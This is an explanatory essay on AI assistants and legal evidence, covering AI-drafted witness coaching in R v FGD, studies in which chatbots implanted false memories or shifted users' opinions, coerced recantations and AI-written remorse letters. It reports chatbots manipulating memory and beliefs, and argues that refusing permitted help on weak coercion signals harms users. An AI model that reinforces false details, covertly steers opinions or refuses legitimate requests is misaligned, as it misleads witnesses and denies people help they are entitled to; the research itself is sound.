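That seems to be what happened in *R v FGD*, a rape prosecution at Lewes Crown Court. The judgment leaves out identifying details and refers to the complainant as "they". The complainant was the only prosecution witness and had been under the influence of alcohol and drugs on the night of the alleged rape. Both their consent and their capacity to consent were in dispute.

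During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and produced screenshots to answer the challenge. When the prosecution tried to use the screenshots the next day, the defence asked to see the whole phone, and the judge ordered a full download.

The two downloaded documents contained a summary of what the complainant recalled, followed by 24 questions a defence barrister might ask, each with a suggested answer. The headings included "On Consent and Capacity" and "On Your Behaviour After". The warm introduction urged the complainant to have someone with them and promised one clear picture of the night that would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". A summary written to show this is unlikely to dwell on inconsistencies.

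The complainant said they had put material into AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that a chatbot had written the documents and suspected that a person had, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that AI wrote them.

Defence counsel argued that cross-examination could no longer separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. The trial judge agreed that a fair trial was impossible and stayed the case, which would have ended it. On appeal, the prosecution did not deny that the documents were coaching. It argued that the judge could have dealt with them by adjourning, starting again with a new jury, or letting the jury read the documents and hear the complainant questioned about them. The defence replied that the suggested answers concerned the most important parts of the evidence, so no jury could tell how much influence they had had.

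On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the stay and ordered a retrial. A stay is a last resort, and the trial judge had not explained why a jury could not assess this witness with the help of the documents and a firm direction from the judge, as the *Momodou* jury had done.

The appeal judges gave particular weight to the timing. The complainant's evidence-in-chief (the account a witness gives for the side that calls them) was a police interview recorded soon after the complaint. As the judges understood it, that was years before the complainant used AI, and there were also texts to friends from the time. If so, the coaching could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. The judges also observed that coaching usually happens in private, but here everything the AI "coach" had supplied was on record and a jury could read it.

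The point about the record is weaker than it looks, because a jury might read the suggested answers without learning what the complainant had said before seeing them. The judges said they did not know what prompts the complainant had typed, and the introduction refers to things the complainant had already shared.

The point about timing is strong, but many other witnesses could not rely on it. In an English civil or family case, the written statement is normally the witness's evidence-in-chief. If an assistant helped the father write his, there may be no earlier account to compare it with, unless he texted somebody that evening.

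The judgment ends by warning that witnesses for either side "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. In an extreme case, a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. Complainants in sexual cases also risk a wider search of their phones. The warning goes further than the ban on coaching. It would discourage a witness even from asking a chatbot how cross-examination works, although *Momodou* allows other people to explain this.

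Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) compares *FGD* with a High Court trial from earlier in the year, in which a claimant received live coaching during cross-examination through smart glasses linked to his phone. The judge rejected all his evidence, including his written statement. The complainant in *FGD* had used the documents before going into the witness box and, as far as the judgment shows, had no help while answering questions.

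### What American lawyers may do with a witness

The *FGD* judgment states that witness training is forbidden "in all jurisdictions". Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) treats this as a message to lawyers in both the civil and criminal courts of England. The phrase can't include the United States, where a lawyer who fails to prepare a witness may be breaking a professional duty.

According to the American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), lawyers may identify likely cross-examination, use documents to refresh a witness's memory and suggest words that make the witness's meaning clear. They may also tell the witness what other people are expected to say and explore the witness's own version in light of it. Lord Justice Judge feared almost exactly this. The Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the line on ethical witness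 preparation* adds that preparation can include rehearsing the testimony.

The main limit on preparing a witness is truthfulness. A lawyer may tell a witness that "I do not recall" is a proper answer when it is true, but may not say "The less you recall the better." It is also misconduct to ask a witness to play down the number of preparation sessions. The opinion uses the word "coach" only for conduct that is unethical or doubtful, so American lawyers can condemn coaching while doing much of what an English court would call coaching.

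The American Bar Association considers it unresolved how far a lawyer may script otherwise truthful testimony. It cites a federal court in Illinois that did not treat question-and-answer scripts as prohibited coaching, and one in California that called it unacceptable to direct a witness to use or avoid particular words. A document like the one in *FGD* might therefore be lawful if an American lawyer had prepared it and every suggested answer was true, but lawyers have lost their licences for helping witnesses to lie.

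American rules mostly concern whether testimony is true, while English rules also concern whether it is still the witness's own. Both prohibit lying, but they differ over an honest witness whose memory has shifted during preparation, because neither the witness nor the lawyer would know that anything was false. The case for the English rules therefore depends partly on how easily a conversation can change what an honest person remembers.

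### Chatbots that ask misleading questions

Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a question can change a witness's answer. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question used the word "hit" or "collided".

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested how misleading questions from chatbots affect memory. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store and divided them into four groups of fifty. One group skipped the questioning. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false, such as a reference to the robbers' car when the robbers had arrived on foot. One of these groups used an online form,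 another used a scripted chatbot, and the third used a chatbot built on GPT-4 that also commented on each answer.

The researchers then tested everyone's memory of the video, and tested it again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted as true.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
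| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the day, people who talked to the commenting chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as people who were not questioned. A week later they accepted less than twice as many, because the unquestioned group had begun to make more mistakes. The people who talked to the chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories, and they remained more confident than the unquestioned group a week later.

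The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, which suggests that the harm came more from the comments than from the chat format. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the false answers as consistent with the evidence and to elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo. Loftus, who worked on the study, said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you’re going to affect them".

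This is an early result about a chatbot set up to mislead. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, but it may also praise a witness's answer, restate it more firmly and build on it without knowing what happened.

A newer experiment had similar results but isn't independent, because largely the same team ran it. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested 180 people on an article they had read. They found that a misleading summary of the article increased false memories, and that a misleading conversation about it led to significantly more false recollection. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that participants were tested immediately and that the material had no personal relevance to them.

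Real witnesses differ from these volunteers in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. A father who saw his daughter crying probably has a stronger memory of it than someone who watched strangers on a silent video. But he also has a reason to accept a detail that helps him, and he may discuss the evening with an assistant many times over several months. The experimenters could count false memories because they had the video, but most disputes have no recording to check. The figures therefore don't show what proportion of AI-assisted statements contain a false memory, and they can't help a judge decide whether a particular witness has one.

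### Forgetting where a detail came from

A detail that an assistant suggested does less damage if the witness remembers where it came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this kind of memory with 184 people. Participants came up with solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans and wrote a sentence about each one, using a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later they saw the sentences again and had to say where the ideas had come from.

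Participants identified the source of an idea correctly about 92% of the time when they had done everything themselves. This fell to 64% when the idea was theirs but they had used AI to write the sentence, and to 38% when the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote the sentence. They had only two answers to choose from, so in this last case they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own most of the time. They also overestimated how well they had done.

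The 38% figure is a problem for the own-words rule. A witness who takes a detail from a chatbot and writes it up in his own words has complied with the rule on the surface, but people in the experiment were worst at remembering the source when they had done just that. This lends some support to the word "influenced" in the English proposal of October 2026, though the word is vague. But the experiment tested memory for ideas, and memory for events may be different. People judge where a memory came from partly by its sights and sounds, and the father's memory of the handover has more of these than anyone's memory of a plan to clean up the ocean.

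*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers one possible explanation of how AI suggestions get into a text. People who wrote with an AI assistant shifted from searching their own memories for material to judging and developing what the assistant offered. This is a problem for testimony, because a witness should search his memory before anyone proposes an answer.

Suggestions can change opinions too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

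*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended that work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants did not notice the shift, and that telling them about the bias before or after the task did not reduce it.

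These experiments measured opinions on public questions and did not directly test memory of events. They are more relevant to the judgements in most family statements. Whether a mother who "just shut the door" was being hostile is partly a matter of opinion, and an assistant that keeps offering the word "hostile" could influence how the father sees her. If the finding about warnings carries over to statements, a notice saying that AI may be biased would do little good.

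### Open questions and early accounts

Questions can also help a witness remember. The main difference between questions that help and questions that mislead is whether they contain something the witness has not already said. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, set out the categories researchers use for interviews with children, who are generally easier to lead than adults. The table applies these categories to the handover.

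| Kind of question | Example | Usual effect on a child's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me everything that happened at the door." | Longest and most accurate |
| Cued invitation | "You said she came out crying. Tell me more about that." | More detail on a point the witness raised |
| Directive | "Who was there?" | More focused, generally accurate |
| Option-posing | "Did her mother shout?" | Very brief, with a risk of guessing |
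| Suggestive | "That must have frightened her?" | Highest risk of false information |

Sun and colleagues had 78 children aged six to eight watch a video and answer questions about it. Untrained adults came up with the questions for some children, and ChatGPT came up with them for the others, with a researcher asking them. Recommended types of open question drew out more correct information, whoever came up with them. ChatGPT asked fewer questions and drew out less false information in total, but not less per question. It did not use a higher proportion of recommended questions than the adults did. With suitable instructions, a chatbot can interview about as well as an untrained person, though that is a modest standard.

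Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found a clearer benefit for adults. Their 90 participants witnessed a staged event. Ten minutes later, a third of them gave a brief account to a person, a third gave one to the ChatCharlie chatbot, and the rest gave none. The chatbot asked a fixed series of simple questions based on police guidance and stored the answers. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

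People who had used ChatCharlie then recalled about 57 correct details on average, against 52 for those who had first spoken to a person and 38 for those who had given no early account. The difference between the chatbot and the person was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 89% after ChatCharlie, 90% after a person and 85% after neither, and the groups that recalled more did not make significantly more errors. The paper is inconsistent about invented details. According to its text, people invented fewer after an early account, but its averages are higher for both groups that gave one, so it's safer to draw no conclusion about them.

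The benefit came from recalling the event within minutes, before the memory had settled, so a father who first opens a chatbot three months after the handover has missed most of it. He can still write down everything he remembers before he asks an assistant anything, leaving in his doubts and the contradiction about the time. ChatCharlie also stopped once it had stored the answers, whereas a general-purpose assistant will usually offer to turn them into a statement. Even if it has asked only open questions, its draft may change "about six i think" to "6 pm".

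## Undue influence: when the words or the decision belong to someone else

Unlike the father in the earlier example, many people who ask for a statement are being influenced by someone else, and sometimes that person has already decided what the statement will contain. Suppose a woman who reported her boyfriend for hitting her asks an assistant to help her tell the police she got it wrong. Her request may look the same whether she did get it wrong or he rang her last night and told her what to write.

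Judges have dealt with undue influence most fully in property disputes, where they can set aside a gift or contract that someone made under it. Their reasoning is useful well beyond property, although different rules govern testimony and guilty pleas.

### Pressure, trust and the burden of proof

The classic English case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). A woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave almost all her property to its lady superior. The sisterhood's rules forbade members to take outside advice without the superior's permission. The woman later left and sued to recover what remained of her money. The judges thought the law would have let her undo the gift, but most held that she had waited too long.

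The modern account of the doctrine comes from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. It covered eight cases in which a wife had given a bank a charge over her home to secure her husband's debts or his company's. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, looked at how the signer had come to want the transaction. Actual undue influence means open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, which the person complaining must prove. Presumed undue influence covers influence by people who had no need to threaten the signer, because the signer already trusted or depended on them.

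To raise the presumption, the signer must prove a relationship of trust or dominance and a transaction that calls for an explanation. The judge may then infer that the other party abused the relationship, unless that party produces evidence to the contrary. The test for the transaction comes from Lord Justice Lindley in *Allcard*, who asked whether a gift was "so large as not to be reasonably accounted for" by friendship, family feeling, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls observed that without this requirement, the courts would have to treat a child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect. A transaction that is worse for the vulnerable person requires a stronger explanation.

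In some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the signer does not have to prove that they trusted the other person. The court takes the other person's influence as given, though the transaction must still call for an explanation. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because there is nothing strange about a wife making her husband a large gift.

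Whether the father can rely on the presumption depends largely on his relationship with the other person. If he signs his former partner's terms and regrets it, he can't easily rely on it, because he was negotiating against her and did not trust her to look after his interests. He would have to prove actual pressure. But suppose his older brother has handled his money since the drinking got bad, and the brother gets him to sign over his half of a flat. The father trusted his brother with his affairs, and people don't ordinarily give away half a flat, so the brother would have to explain the transfer.

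The doctrine of undue influence applies to influence that somebody has misused, not to persuasion alone. Lord Nicholls warned judges not to condemn a husband for talking up the prospects of his business, because some exaggeration is natural.

### What independent advice can do

The usual safeguard is advice from someone outside the relationship. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls set out what a solicitor should tell a wife before she signs. The solicitor should meet her face to face, without her husband, and explain in plain language what the documents are, what she could lose by signing them, including her home, and how serious the risk is. The solicitor should also make clear that the decision is hers alone and check whether she wants to go ahead.

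The solicitor doesn't have to approve of the decision. A competent adult may make a bad bargain for her own reasons. The solicitor should give her reasoned advice against it and then respect her choice, and should stop acting only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

Lawyers for the wives told the court that such advice was often perfunctory and the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls responded by making the solicitor's duties more specific, which addresses careless advice but not fear. He accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still act under someone else's influence. Lord Bingham thought the safeguards would virtually eliminate the risk of a husband misleading his wife about the facts but only reduce the risk of coercion.

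The judges also had to decide what a bank should do, since it knows little about the marriage beyond the paperwork. They kept the very low threshold for action that the House of Lords had set in an earlier case, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, and required a modest response. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take steps to make sure she understands the risk, normally by getting a solicitor's confirmation. It does not have to investigate whether her husband has pressured her. Lord Nicholls thought that an investigation in every case would be "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive", and that many wives would be outraged by the questions. An AI assistant is in much the same position as the bank, but has less information.

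### California's four factors

Section 15610.70 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". It requires a court to consider four factors.

| Factor | Evidence the court may consider |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, disability, age, emotional distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew of it |
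| Apparent authority of the influencer | Being a relative, carer, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert |
| Tactics | Controlling medication, sleep, information or contact with others; using affection or intimidation; haste and secrecy |
| Fairness of the result | The cost to the victim, what the victim got in return, and any departure from earlier intentions |

An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. A court doesn't have to find all four factors, according to *Undue Influence*, a set of slides by Quinn and Heisler (2019). The statute lists affection beside intimidation, so a loving manner doesn't rule out undue influence. The slides trace the definition to a study that called for a screening tool for adult protective services, whose staff often see this kind of pressure before other professionals do.

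The section is part of California's law on the abuse of older and dependent adults. The bill that added it covered property lost through an agreement, gift or bequest, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. English law also applies the doctrine to contracts, gifts and wills, but someone who challenges a will must prove coercion and cannot rely on the presumption.

### Testimony and guilty pleas have their own rules

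A court can undo a bargain or gift obtained through undue influence, but a witness statement is not a transaction that can be undone. If someone pressures a witness to change an account, the judge or jury has to decide which version to believe, and the state may prosecute whoever applied the pressure. American federal law makes it a crime to use threats or corrupt persuasion to influence testimony. In England, the same conduct can amount to witness intimidation or perverting the course of justice.

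A guilty plea must be voluntary. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the judge questions the defendant in open court and must be satisfied that the plea did not result from force, threats or promises outside the plea agreement. This check is less useful if the defendant reads out answers an AI assistant prepared.

The witness may also commit a crime. In *R v A* (2010), a Court of Appeal case, a woman called the police in November 2009 and said that her husband had raped her. Prosecutors charged him with six counts of rape. In January she asked to withdraw her complaint but still said it was true, and the prosecution went ahead. In February she told the police that the allegations were false and signed a statement saying so. Prosecutors then dropped the case against her husband and charged her.

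She later said the rapes had happened and her retraction was false. Her husband's sister had visited and advised her to say she had made them up, telling her she would get only a suspended sentence because she had children at home. She pleaded guilty to perverting the course of justice, and a judge sent her to prison for eight months. The Court of Appeal replaced the prison term with a community sentence. The Lord Chief Justice said that people who withdraw truthful complaints of domestic crime usually do so under pressure that is "sometimes immensely subtle".

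She then appealed against the conviction itself and lost. According to the court's summary, *A v R* (2012), the pressure on her was a reason for a lighter sentence but not a defence, because nobody had threatened her with violence when she retracted. Courts can undo a gift of half a flat because of subtle pressure from a trusted person, but such pressure did not excuse this woman for signing a false statement.

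Prosecutors later changed their approach, and counsel for the prosecution accepted that she would not have been charged under later guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales. The Director of Public Prosecutions issued this guidance in July 2011 and for 17 months personally reviewed cases involving allegedly false allegations of rape or domestic violence (CPS, 2013). The current version, *Perverting the Course of Justice and Wasting Police Time*, covers people who retract an allegation and people who later withdraw the retraction.

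The woman acted lawfully in January when she said that she no longer wanted the case to continue, but she committed a crime in February when she said that what she had alleged never happened. This difference matters to anyone who drafts such documents. If a user asks an assistant for "a statement to drop the charges", the assistant could easily write "the allegations I made were untrue" because it sounds more complete than "I don't want to go on with this".

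Neither sentence necessarily ends the case. The CPS's *Domestic Abuse* guidance explains how prosecutors can ask a court to admit a victim's original statement if she retracts it, is too frightened to give evidence or contradicts it in the witness box. It warns that the defendant, either family or others in the community may have pressed her to say she can't remember. In The National Archives' *Bashir, R. v*, the complainant tried to withdraw her allegations, and the jury took all three of her statements into the jury room. Scottish prosecutors likewise decide on the evidence and the public interest, under COPFS's *Statement of prosecution policy in cases involving domestic abuse* (2022). So a user who believes that her signature will bring her partner home may be wrong about that too.

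### How jailed men talked their partners into recanting

A recantation is a statement withdrawing an earlier allegation or account. Some of the best evidence on how one person gets another to recant comes from a jail in Washington State that records prisoners' telephone calls. For *Meet me at the hill where we used to park*, Bonomi, Gangamma and colleagues (2011) obtained recordings for 25 couples in which the man was awaiting prosecution for serious domestic violence. They analysed between 30 and 192 minutes of calls for each of the 17 couples in which the woman decided to recant. The other eight sets of recordings were unusable or did not fit the study, for example because the man was talking to someone else. In these severe cases, women had suffered broken bones, and several had lost consciousness when their partners strangled them.

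The researchers described five stages:

1. The couple argue about what happened. The woman holds to her account and may call him an abuser.
2. He plays down the violence and describes how much he is suffering in jail.
3. They talk about their love, their memories and life without each other, and often about the people who don't understand them.
4. He asks her to recant and she agrees.
5. They work out a new version of events and what each of them will say.

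Couples did not always go through these stages in order, and the men played down the violence throughout. The turning point was usually an appeal to sympathy. One woman refused to help and threatened to tell the police about earlier violence. Her partner then talked of suicide and asked whether he could say goodbye. She spent the rest of the calls calming him and promising to help get him out.

In the final stage, some men dictated what to say. One told his partner to tell the court that her police statement was a lie and that she had been angry because she thought he was cheating. He thought she might get five or ten days in jail, while he was facing 60 to 90. But the women also contributed. One woman had accused her partner of trying to force her car off the road, and she herself proposed a new version in which he took the wheel to pull her back to safety.

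An assistant would find it hard to recognise that second woman. If she had asked for help with her statement that evening, she would have described the new version in her own words and wanted to send it, so the own-words rule would not have protected her.

Only one man made a direct threat. Bonomi told Grabmeier (2011), in *Jailhouse phone calls reveal why domestic violence victims recant*, that she did not think the men avoided threats because they were being recorded. She thought they had calculated that threats were less likely to work. She may be right, but the men heard an automated warning at the start of each call that the jail was recording it, and threatening a witness is a crime. The calls are therefore better evidence that appeals to sympathy work than that threats are rare.

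The researchers also had no recordings of couples in which the woman did not recant, so they could not tell whether the men in such couples made the same appeals without success. They noticed that women resisted more strongly while friends or relatives were with them, although all of these women eventually recanted.

Bonomi and David Martin, a prosecutor and co-author of the 2011 study, later wrote a book about jail calls. *How Abusers Coerce Recantation*, an article on DomesticShelters.org, describes the book's findings, which include the same five stages but more violence. Some men sent friends to pressure their partners. One told his friends to rape his partner if she refused to recant. Others told the children to ask their mother why she kept putting their father in jail. A woman might therefore hear only affection from the man himself while someone else threatened her.

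Abusers can also use guilt outside jail. In interviews for *Don’t You Love Me?*, women in rural areas described partners who tried to win them back with apologies, gifts and offers to go to counselling.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. The DomesticShelters.org article says studies found survivors recanting or refusing to support prosecution in 80% of domestic violence cases that reach court. Bonomi and colleagues cited reports of recantation rates of "as many as 80 percent" but noted that rigorous studies were lacking. Women also withdraw because they depend on the man's income, fear deportation or distrust the courts, and they can have these reasons without anyone telling them what to say.

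Some recantations are true. In 1977 an Illinois teenager, Cathleen Crowell, reported a rape, and a jury convicted Gary Dotson. She admitted in 1985 that she had made it up, but the judge did not believe her. DNA testing cleared Dotson, and a court threw out his conviction in 1989. An assistant that refused to help with recantations would turn away people like Crowell who are trying to correct a false accusation.

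### What an assistant can see in a chat

A coached user is someone whose request or account of events another person is directing. An assistant may notice signs of coaching, but each sign also has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | What the user might write | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in another voice | "It needs to say I was drunk and can't remember" | A solicitor or advocate gave her notes, or a relative is typing for her |
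| A sudden reversal | On Monday she wanted an order to keep him away; on Thursday she wants him home | She got advice, remembered more, or her first account was wrong |
| A deadline set by the other party | "He says it has to be in by five today" | Settlement offers expire, and the date may really be the court's |
| A result that benefits someone else | She gives up her share of the house and gets nothing | She is generous, or she would rather lose the money than keep fighting |

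These signs overlap with the California factors. The statute lists haste as a tactic, and a reversal is a departure from earlier intentions. But a judge applying the statute hears from both sides and can study the whole relationship, while an assistant has only one person's messages. If it keeps no memory of earlier chats, it can't see a reversal unless the user mentions it.

Small signs of influence are easy to misread. When the woman in *R v A* was explaining to police why she had retracted, she said "our thinking was", and the officer stopped her to ask about "our". She answered that she and her husband had discussed it, but that she had suggested it and he hadn't been happy with it. The appeal judges called the officer's remark extremely pertinent. The exchange showed that the couple had planned the retraction together, but it did not settle how free she had been.

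An assistant also can't tell who is typing or reading. A solicitor following *Etridge* meets the wife without her husband, but in a chat he may be reading over her shoulder or writing in her name. A question such as "Is he making you do this?" could put her in danger if he reads it later. It is safer to ask what she wants to happen and to mention independent help in terms that would suit any user.

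### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a fairly good sign of coercion would often be a false alarm, because most people who ask for help with a statement are probably not being coerced. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to draft a withdrawal, waiver or settlement, and 50 of them are being coerced. Suppose also that a warning sign of coercion appears in 60% of the coerced requests and 10% of the others.

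| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not coerced | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The assistant would flag 125 people and be right about 30 of them, or 24%. The sign is still informative, since the overall rate of coercion is only 5%. But an assistant that refused to help anyone it flagged would turn away 95 people who were making their own decisions, and it would still help 20 people who were being coerced.

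The result depends heavily on how common coercion is. If 200 of the 1,000 users were acting under coercion, the same sign would appear in 120 of their requests and 80 of the others, so 60% of the flagged requests would involve coercion. An assistant should therefore take a deadline more seriously when a user wants to retract an allegation of violence than when they want to settle a dispute over a deposit. Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than simply multiplying their effects would suggest, because they also tend to occur together for innocent reasons. For example, somebody settling a case on a lawyer's advice may well have notes in the lawyer's voice, a change of position and a deadline.

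A coerced retraction can still go ahead if the AI refuses to help. A woman whose partner wants the statement by five o'clock can write it by hand, or he can write it for her, and she then loses the one conversation in which somebody might have told her that she had a choice. Refusal also harms the 95, some of whom are trying to correct a false accusation or end a lawsuit they can't afford. A 24% chance of coercion is therefore not enough reason to refuse, even if a false alarm does much less harm than a coerced retraction.

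A question or an offer of independent help is much less of a burden on everyone. The assistant can explain what the document would do, point out that the user doesn't have to sign it today, and suggest a solicitor or a domestic abuse adviser who works for her alone. This is close to what the House of Lords required of banks. Lord Nicholls objected that investigating every case would be expensive, intrusive and inconclusive. Expense hardly applies to a chatbot, but a question can still be intrusive, and the answer may still be inconclusive because a frightened woman may say that she is fine.

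If a user says that her partner did hit her but asks for a convincing statement that he didn't, the assistant knows the statement would be false and should not write it, whatever the chance that he is behind the request. It can still explain that asking to withdraw her complaint is different from saying he never hit her.

### Can an assistant exert undue influence itself?

The pressure might also come from an assistant. Suppose the father has talked to one every night for months about his former partner. It keeps telling him that her offer is an insult, or that he should accept it and move on, and he does what it suggests.

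Existing doctrine could arguably cover this. The judges in *Etridge* declined to draw up a closed list of relationships and asked whether one party had placed enough trust in the other. California's list of people with apparent authority includes an "expert", and many users treat an assistant as one. The influencer doesn't have to intend harm either. In a 2002 judgment published by BAILII, a free online law library, Sir Martin Nourse quoted a remark from *Allcard* that a wrongful act by the recipient is not the reason courts set gifts aside. Experiments on biased writing assistants, in which people's attitudes shifted without their noticing, make the factual side of the argument more plausible.

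The arguments against are stronger as the law stands. Undue influence is something one person does to another, and an assistant is not a legal person. It owns nothing and gains nothing from the father's signature, whereas the typical wrongdoer in Lord Nicholls's account puts his own interests ahead of those of the person who trusted him. The remedy also fits badly. If the assistant talks the father into accepting his former partner's terms, setting them aside would penalise her, even though she may not have known he used an assistant. Courts traditionally let a party who didn't know about the influence keep the bargain. *O'Brien*, which *Etridge* later clarified, made an exception for guarantees, where the bank can see that the arrangement is one-sided.

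The company that runs an assistant would be a more natural target for an undue influence claim than the assistant itself. If a lonely man came to trust a chatbot and it persuaded him to buy an expensive subscription from its maker, there would be a relationship of trust, a transaction that calls for an explanation and a legal person who gained from it. Complaints about bad advice raise different questions. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, for example, an insurer sued over ChatGPT's part in a user's attempt to reopen a settled claim.

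It is also doubtful whether an assistant can serve as the independent adviser. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls quoted an earlier judge who wanted advice "removed entirely from the suspected atmosphere". An assistant can explain a document in plain language at any hour and has no stake in the family, but it knows only what the user types. If the father's brother has told him the transfer is just a tax formality, the father will describe it to the assistant that way. A solicitor would ask the brother's bank or lawyer for the papers and refuse to confirm anything until they arrived.

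## Letters of remorse at sentencing and statements to parole boards

A letter of remorse does nothing for a defendant if the judge thinks he doesn't mean it, even if he wrote every word himself. In this it differs from a contract, which binds a person who signs it without enthusiasm, provided nobody pressured or misled him.

Judges reduce sentences for remorse because a person who sees the harm they did seems less blameworthy than one who is indifferent, and perhaps less likely to reoffend. An apology may also help the victim. *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings* (Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which judges and jurors said that remorse played a critical part in their decisions. Parole boards are deciding whether to release someone early, so they care about remorse mainly as a sign that the person has changed.

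### What judges accept as proof of remorse

New Zealand courts usually reduce a sentence by between 5% and 15% for remorse. In *Jones v Police* (2024), the Court of Appeal repeated its rule that remorse need not be extraordinary but must be genuine, and that the defendant has to prove it. Judges look for "tangible evidence", such as taking part in restorative justice (typically a meeting with the victim), paying reparation voluntarily or repairing harm to the community.

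Simon Jones, who had possessed child exploitation material, offered $10,000 to charity but had not paid it by the time he was sentenced. The sentencing judge accepted that the offer might have been motivated by remorse but worried that it would look like "paying for a reduction". Jones received a 10% reduction in his sentence for remorse and rehabilitation together, which the appeal judges thought might be generous.

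Vernon Tava's *No sentencing discount for remorse for mere willingness to participate* (2024) lists other examples of sentencing discounts. One defendant received a 16% discount after making an "utmost effort" to take part in restorative justice, pleading guilty early, going to counselling and tackling a drinking problem. Another received 8% for genuinely expressing remorse and paying reparation.

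A letter on its own is much weaker evidence, because the writer knows what the judge hopes to read and gains by writing it. The NZ Herald reports the appeal of a burglar named Green, who produced a letter of remorse on the day of his sentencing while still denying one of the offences. The appeal judge said nobody could criticise the sentencing judge for being sceptical.

In *Grant v R* (2024), another Court of Appeal case, Grant wrote in a letter that he accepted the charges, took responsibility and knew the crime was not victimless, and he apologised to everyone affected. The judges refused to admit the letter, partly because its general tenor was that he had been ignorant and duped. An AI assistant could have removed that tenor in seconds, which would have made the letter read better but deprived the judges of a clue to what Grant really thought.

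### The Christchurch arson case

Michae Ngaire Win pleaded guilty to offences including arson, burglary and assault. The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* describes the offences. In June 2024, Win burned down the house she was renting in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the owners' insurance did not cover the cost of replacing it. When police tried to arrest her that October, she fought them and spat in a paramedic's face. The following January she bit an officer's arm and, according to the judge, took delight in telling the officer that she had Aids.

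Win wrote two letters of apology, one to the judge and one to the victims, as Landymore reports in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*. At the sentencing in February 2026, Judge Tom Gilbert said that "out of curiosity" he had asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending". The ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* quotes the hearing transcript, in which he said it was "immediately apparent" that AI had generated her letters, "albeit with tweaks around the edges".

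Comparing letters in this way is a rough test, since people wrote formulaic letters of remorse long before chatbots. But Win admitted using AI to "help" when her lawyer, Cindy Lee, asked her in the dock. Lee argued that some defendants can't find the right words and shouldn't be blamed for using new technology.

Judge Gilbert partly agreed. He called AI "a good tool", said not everyone is good with words and did not think poorly of Win for using it. But he said AI "undermines the sentiments" of an apology, and that "simply producing a computer-generated letter does not really take me anywhere" in deciding whether remorse was genuine.

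Press reports disagree about who said that using AI did not mean Win lacked remorse. The Otago Daily Times reports that the prosecutor, Jade Lancaster, conceded this, while The Lawyer Mag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist’s AI-generated apology* attributes the remark to the judge. Either way, the judge's sentence is consistent with that view. Lee had asked for a 10% reduction for remorse, and the judge gave 5%, which he said people might view as "reasonably generous".

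The letters probably hurt Win less than the headlines suggested. The judge started at 45 months and took off 15% for her guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. The full 10% for remorse would have left just under 25 months. Lee had asked for home detention, which New Zealand judges can substitute only for prison terms of two years or less, so Win would still have narrowly missed it unless the judge had rounded down.

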